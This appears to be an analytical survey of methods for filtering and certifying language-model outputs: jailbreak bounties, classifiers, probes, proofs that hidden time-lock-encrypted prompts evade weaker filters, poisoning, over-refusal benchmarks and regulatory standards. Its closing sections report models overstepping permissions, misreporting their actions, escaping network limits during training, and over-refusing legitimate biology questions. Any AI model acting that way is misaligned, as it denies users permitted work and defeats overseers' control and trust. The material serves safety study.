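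Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No one submitted an attack that got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only ordinary safety training. The prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%.

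The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of limited use for a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but an attack that works for one step may well work for the next.

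The prototype was far too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The team then built a second version for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted subjects. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations.

The second version blocked 95% of machine-generated jailbreaks of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so chemists and students were probably the most affected.

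These are good results, but they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that was too strict to use, while the usable version was tested only automatically. Raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points would also add 3.8 million refusals per billion conversations.

### A cheaper successor

An answer can look harmless when read without its prompt, so the filter for answers could miss harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters for prompts and answers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

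The first design was a cascade, in which a small filter examines every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger filter. The small filter can be oversensitive because its false alarms only use some extra computation and don't block anyone.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations after each token. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate small language model. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate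 classifiers.

Two conversations can start with the same harmless words even if only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. The team gave more weight during training to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could rate a harmless opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part began. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the filter.

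The table compares the versions. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious failures per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
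| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The improvement in safety is less certain, because the final version's failure rate comes from a single failure in about 198,000 queries. That result is consistent with a true rate of 28 per million, which is worse than the older pair's measured rate.

The paper contrasts the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.38% is an increase in refusals, while the 0.05% is the total share of traffic that the filter flagged. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison.

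In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a way to make it answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find a fully successful universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme in which nobody succeeds is therefore only moderate evidence that a filter can withstand the most capable attackers.

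*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google, 2026) uses a similar design with two thresholds. The probe's score settles clear cases, and only inputs that score between the thresholds go to a larger model. Google's team measured false alarms separately on harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. An average over ordinary traffic would mostly hide these false alarms.

Probes bring back some dependence on the guarded model's training data, because their inputs are activations shaped by that data. If fine-tuning changes those activations, the developer may have to retrain the probe.

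### Moving activations into a safe region

A filter that blocks an answer leaves the user without one. SaP, a method introduced in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), corrects the answer instead. It learns a safe region for the model's activations and moves them back whenever they leave it.

Write a for the activations at one layer and f(a) for a list of features that a small added network extracts from them. The safe region is the set of activations that satisfy K constraints:

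φ_k · f(a) ≤ ξ_k, for k = 1, …, K

Each constraint compares a weighted sum of the features with a limit, and SaP learns both the weights φ_k and the limits ξ_k from texts labelled safe or unsafe. The features that satisfy all the constraints form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Before the model generates each token, SaP checks the constraints. If one fails, SaP looks for the smallest change to the activations that satisfies them all, and the model continues from the changed activations.

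Suppose there are only two features, one for violence with a limit of 3 and one for deceit with a limit of 2. If the model's values are 5 and 1, SaP reduces the first to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The real features are not named this way, but some constraints came to specialise in particular kinds of harm without being given categories. One reacted most strongly to bullying.

Chen, As and Krause tested SaP on three small open models against nine kinds of attack. With SaP, the attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed. SaP's training data included examples of the three attacks that worked best on each model, so the averages partly measure protection against familiar attacks. SaP also made some answers incoherent under attack,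 especially Ministral-8B's.

An ordinary neural network classified texts for Llama2-7B more accurately than SaP (97.3% compared with 91.2%), but it protected the models less well when used to steer them. A filter's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will constrain generation.

SaP resembles a hard constraint but doesn't provide the same guarantee. It takes only a few approximate steps towards the safe region. That region is estimated from labelled examples, so a model inside it can still write something unacceptable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees would need further theory.

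### Checking a text claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a filter with a statistical certificate. The system pauses after each claim (roughly a sentence) while a separate guard model scores the text so far. If the text fails, the system deletes the latest claim and the main model writes another. If the main model gets stuck, the system disturbs the model's stored activations so that it writes something different. In one test this method took less than five seconds per answer, compared with more than forty for generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest.

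To get the certificate, a developer runs the whole system on N test prompts, known as calibration prompts. The guard model gives each answer a risk score between 0 and 1. Write R for the average score in this test and δ for the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. One of the two formulas that Kang and colleagues use finds the limit r, above R, for which

N × [R ln(R/r) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − r))] = ln(1/δ)

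The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities R and r. If all 500 calibration answers score zero and δ is 5%, then r is about 0.6%. Certifying a limit of one in a million would take about three million answers, all scoring zero. The experiments used a much looser target of 10%, and the measured risk stayed below it.

The certificate guarantees much less than "certified safe" suggests. The theorem could be read as limiting the risk of each answer, but its proof limits only the average. That average is also of the guard model's scores, not of actual harm. If the guard wrongly gives zero to every harmful answer in Faroese, those answers don't raise R, and the certificate is the same as if they were harmless. The experiments couldn't detect such mistakes because they defined risk by the guard's own scores.

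The certificate also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A new jailbreak violates this assumption. VALID's certificate avoids this problem because it holds for every prompt. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends heavily on the guard's quality and may fail when users or attackers change their behaviour.

They also argue that checking a text one claim at a time produces the ideal filtered model, in which permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. The proof assumes that if the guard rejects the beginning of a text, it would also reject the whole. That assumption is doubtful for an essay that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

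Even with this assumption, the claim seems to fail, because the system distorts the text the same way token masking does. Once it has accepted an opening, it rewrites only what follows, so an opening that rarely leads to an acceptable text stays as common as before. The error doesn't affect the certificate, which depends only on measured scores.

### Why meaning is hard to filter

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge what a text means. Their three arguments rest on different assumptions.

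The first is about computer programs, which many language models can write. By Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't verify, as AGDecode does in its stricter setting, but this blocks many good programs too.

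The second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a code in which each sentence stands for another. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that an encoded text is as unacceptable as the original if the user can decode it. A filter that examines only the output has no access to the code. Any acceptable sentence could stand for an unacceptable one, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

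This proof fails if the filter also gets the prompt, which may contain the code. The exchange classifier gets both the prompt and the output, and Sharma and colleagues had already trained their prompt filter to block attempts to set up coded communication. Models also make mistakes with complicated codes, although access to an encoding program could prevent them.

The last argument is that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. One answer might explain how to write a polite payment reminder and another how to design a letterhead, and a user could combine them to forge an invoice. If the user asks for them in separate conversations, a filter that judges each conversation alone has no basis for blocking either. Even a model that can give only two answers could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, much as in Aloni Cohen's coin-toss construction. The argument applies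 to exact rules as well as learned filters.

However, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and for some harms that is the difficult part. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has not helped anyone write a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

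### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter usually uses a small fraction of the computing power of the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can make some harmful prompts impossible to detect.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version asks for the remainder when a number r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q:

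r^(2^t) mod n

Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to do all t squarings, one after another. Someone who knows p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Someone without the primes would need ten squarings to reach 16. With large primes and a large t, the shortcut can take a fraction of a second while the squarings take hours.

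In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, but replaces the random numbers that normally determine the choice of words with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary prompt. The guarded model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted instruction from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

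The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, this works on some model. It assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals.

Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, the hidden prompts get past every filter that runs in feasible time, including filters slower than the model. For outputs, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful answers are indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. In this construction, whether an answer is harmful depends on a message hidden in it, and neither the filter nor the model can look up the true verdict. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates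 the result on outputs as a security game, a format that specifies exactly what the attacker can access.

### How far the proofs apply

Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They give the example of a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network, through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a fair warning about a model from an untrusted source, but less of a concern for a model that nobody designed to solve hidden puzzles.

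The proofs also describe the worst case. They establish that some harmful texts will get past a filter, but not how often users will produce such texts. A filter could miss one harmful output in a hundred or one in a million and still be consistent with every theorem here. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about alignment in general, accepts that computational limits don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

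Average failure rates have to be measured. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave simple filters more and more computation and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero. They interpret this as a sign of a lasting minimum level of harm. But they measured harm with keywords, and their filters relied largely on keywords and similar surface patterns. A filter that can't recognise some kind of harm won't learn to by examining more candidate outputs, so the levelling off may reflect the limits of these filters more than the limits of filtering in general.

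A developer can also try to avoid the main theorem's assumptions by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. Such a filter could solve the puzzle, so the main theorem on prompts would no longer apply, although the results with keys and the result on outputs still would. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the model. This isn't always true, since a system can be good at recognising questions about weapons and bad at everything else. But the filter would need far more computing power than the cascades above.

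Access to the model's internals is the more promising way around these proofs, because they all concern filters without it. In the construction for prompts, the model has to decrypt the harmful instruction before following it, and a probe might detect the instruction at that point. This hasn't been proved, and the probe would have to recognise a kind of activation that may never have come up in its training. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires more than an external filter. The company that runs the model can use a probe, but a customer or regulator who can only send prompts and read answers can't, so the proofs still apply to any filter they build.

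## Who decides what is acceptable, and how could anyone check that a model complies?

A filter, a grammar or a reference model can keep outputs out of U even if U is poorly chosen. None of them helps decide what belongs in U, so someone has to make that decision. Customers and regulators then need to find out whether a model meets the standard, usually without access to its internals.

### How a toxicity score became a standard

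Early research on toxic language models often relied on an automatic classifier to measure toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that even basic methods could improve a model's score from such a classifier. But the detoxified models became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the classifier when it gave high toxicity scores to text from heavily detoxified models.

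*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same side effect with several methods, including a classifier that guides decoding, as in PPLM. Detoxification raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, much more for African-American English and for text that mentions minority identities than for English associated with white speakers. The quality of the models' continuations also fell when the prompt was in African-American English.

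The study attributes this to misleading correlations in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers. Texts that are written in African-American English or mention minorities are labelled "toxic" more often than they should be, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. People who write in that dialect may then have to change how they write, or hide who they are, to get good service from the model.

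The people who labelled the toxicity classifier's training data set a standard that counts a dialect as unacceptable, though presumably nobody wanted this. Any method that reduced the classifier's score enforced that standard, and a developer who looked only at the score would have considered the result a success.

### Refusing legitimate questions

Over-refusal is a similar problem in recent models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. It found that 30.2% of responses were refusals, and that three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its high refusal rate did not reflect good judgement about risk.

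The measured rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The 30.2% figure covers direct and indirect refusals. Counting responses that didn't address the prompt at all raises it to 31.5%, and counting partial answers raises it to 47.3%. A partial answer may be right for a question about a dangerous pathogen but useless for one about yeast, so none of these figures is the true rate of over-refusal.

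*BioTIER* (2026), another biology test, has separate sets of prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer. Its researchers first tested four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026, then repeated the tests in July with the same prompts and grading to see whether the models' behaviour had changed. Retesting is sensible because a company can alter a model on its own servers, or the filters around it, without changing the name, so a good result in May may not hold in July.

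### Who writes the standards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. (This constitution is much broader than the list of subjects behind Anthropic's classifiers.) Both prohibit a few things absolutely, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and leave most other cases to the model's judgement or to instructions from its users. Each company wrote its own document and can revise it.

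In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method called safe completions, which applies the safety policy to the model's output instead of the user's request. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. The new method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy, so a model can answer part of a question or give only general advice. *RefusalBench* would probably class many such answers as partial compliance, which counts as refusal in its broadest measure but not in its main one.

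China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its national standards body issued the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists 31 risks, including discrimination, false and harmful information, infringement of copyright and privacy, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and harm to the national image.

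Unlike the companies' documents, the standard has numerical pass marks, and it covers the training data as well as the outputs. A provider must not use a data source if more than 5% of a random sample is illegal or harmful, and must filter all data before training. An appendix recommends these tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
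| Training data, with keywords or a classifier | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, with keywords or a classifier | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 1,000 questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks, and the two sets of 300 come from banks of at least 500 each. The sample sizes are reference methods, but the main text requires 90% of answers to be acceptable. It defines a model's output as what the model produces before any other processing, so a provider can't rely on a separate filter to reach 90%.

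The checks on training data would remove a very bad source but miss a small, deliberate attack. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents. If these were hidden among 500 million others, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of including any. The automatic check of 10% of the data would include about 25, but a keyword search or classifier might not recognise them. The standard also calls for providers to test their models regularly for backdoors, but doesn't specify how.

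The standard's drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore helped write the rules that apply to them, though they don't control those rules the way OpenAI and Anthropic control their own. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), CSET's English translation of the standard, includes an introductory note expressing doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

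### When reasonable people disagree

An essay that calls for an end to one-party rule would probably count as incitement under the Chinese standard, but in many other countries it is ordinary political speech. A filter could enforce either view equally well, and its error rate would not help anyone choose between them.

Under the Chinese standard, a model can't comply by refusing every sensitive question. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The model has to answer nearly all of them without producing any of the 31 risks, so the standard restricts the views it may express as well as the subjects it may discuss.

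Collecting more opinions doesn't settle disagreements about what is acceptable. Suppose ten people rate an essay and six find it acceptable. If a developer trains a filter on the majority's verdict, this essay gets the same label as one that all ten accepted. The developer could instead train the filter to predict the share of raters who find an essay acceptable, but would then have to choose a threshold. This essay, at 60%, would pass a threshold of 50% but not one of 70%.

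A better approach is to limit absolute prohibitions to the few outputs that almost everyone rejects, and to let users or businesses choose their own settings for the rest. The companies' documents do this to some extent. Adjustable settings work for matters of taste, such as swearing in fiction, but not when an output harms someone other than the user, because a person whom a model defames can't protect themselves by changing their own settings.

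People harmed by a standard also need a way to object to it. The Chinese standard requires services to accept complaints from the public and to set a deadline for dealing with them. Complaints could reveal problems like the one with African-American English, which the usual toxicity scores had missed.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

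p = 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test per second.

The Chinese tests are far too small to support claims of this kind, and their pass marks don't require such claims. Even if a model refused all 300 of the questions it should refuse, the result would only support the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. If it just passed, with 285 refusals, its true refusal rate could plausibly be between 92% and 97%.

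The formula also requires independent tests, and 3,000 rewordings of thirty questions are not independent. Like Kang and colleagues' certificate, it depends on realistic test prompts and a reliable grader. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Very low failure rates matter because small risks accumulate. The chance of at least one failure in n independent outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

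| Failure rate per output | 1,000 outputs | 1 million outputs | 1 billion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

With a failure rate of one in a million, a million outputs contain one failure on average. The chance that they contain at least one is only 63%, because some sets of a million contain two or more failures and others contain none.

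### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests use many prompts but draw only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times, without jailbreaks. They compared the results with a single answer per question, for which the model always chose the most likely next token. Another model judged the answers.

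| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many attempts, the judge's mistakes also add up. If it mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of the questions would appear in the last column even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. However, the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. Unless it makes many more mistakes with Llama-3.1-8B's answers, most of the 74% for that model must be real.

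Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, much as in preventive steering. They draw answers y from this version and weight each harmful one by

p(y | x) / q(y | x)

where p is the original model and q the unsafe version. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an estimate of the original model's failure rate.

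For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 draws from the unsafe version, the answer will appear about 250 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and averaging over the 500 draws gives 0.0001, the correct rate. In 500 draws from the original model, the answer would probably not have appeared.

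The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison used 10,000 brute-force samples per question, too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the original model sometimes produces but the unsafe version almost never does. Mixing the two models reduces this risk. Each estimate also applies to only one exact prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

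### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than the one they tested. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer. They then plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme value theory says they should fall roughly on a straight line, and extended that line to the larger set.

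Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. It predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

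Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes and models they tried. Some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they might lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

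This is impressive for such a difficult problem, but most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance, which is easy to calculate. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, and the forecasts were still good. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but in one application they found that it overestimated more as the forecasts extended further. They assumed that the larger set would contain the same kinds of prompts as the smaller one, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt.

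Other methods approach a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts and keeps those with, say, the longest tenth of answers. It then makes small changes to these prompts, keeps only the changes that still produce answers at least that long, and repeats the process with a higher minimum length. If three rounds each keep a tenth, and 40% of the last set reach the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. An outsider can use the method because it needs only prompts and answers. Sometimes 200 answers were enough.

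The approach requires a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing the failure. Length works as such a score, but a backdoor triggered only by an exact phrase may give no sign that a prompt is getting closer. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often a failure will happen in real use. OpenAI has a method for estimating that frequency by simulating realistic conversations, but says it becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough.

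These estimates are hard to check for the same reason they are hard to make. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), ordinary sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since both almost always give zero failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates that accounts for the different consequences of guessing too low and too high. But it deals with the chance that a model's most likely next token is a particular one, which is far simpler than the chance of a harmful paragraph.

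### Risks that build up over an agent's actions

An agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, usually in many steps. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an unacceptable action, a task with 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Mistakes probably cluster, though, because an agent that misunderstands its task may repeat the same error. At the same average rate per step, fewer tasks would then include unacceptable actions, but those tasks would include more of them.

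Limits on distance from a safe model also add up. Suppose a system keeps each response within a max divergence of 10 bits from the safe model's. Over 20 responses, the limit becomes 200 bits, so a harmful sequence of actions could be up to 2²⁰⁰ times as likely as under the safe model. Even if the safe model gives that sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the bound gives no protection. A developer who wants a guarantee for the whole task has to limit the total divergence across all responses, which leaves very little for each one.

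### When the text doesn't settle the question

A command to delete a folder is acceptable if the owner asked for it, but not if the agent issued it only to free some space. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so no filter that checks only the command can distinguish them, and a grammar can only ensure that the command is syntactically valid. The system also needs a record of what the user has authorised.

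In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

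The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. A locked folder might be an obstacle the user wants the agent to get past, or a limit the user set on purpose. OpenAI plans to investigate why the model got worse at this. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. To check that decision, outsiders would need the model's answers, the test results and the permissions in each test.

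Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident involving a different OpenAI model. An agent in training was supposed to work offline, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The message was unacceptable only because the agent wasn't allowed to use the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

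An agent can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models know when to go ahead with an action and when to hold back. The models wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, but wrongly went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Even at a 1.0% error rate, an agent that faces 100 independent decisions where it should hold back has a 63% chance of taking at least one unauthorised action.

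Developers can enforce some permissions outside the model. An agent without a password for the payment system can't make a payment, whatever data it was trained on. This works like a hard constraint on actions, and its guarantee depends on the people who set the permissions and on the software that enforces them, which had a gap in the September incident. Many permissions are also too vague to enforce this way. An assistant with access to someone's email must be able to send messages, and a password can't restrict it to messages the owner would approve of.
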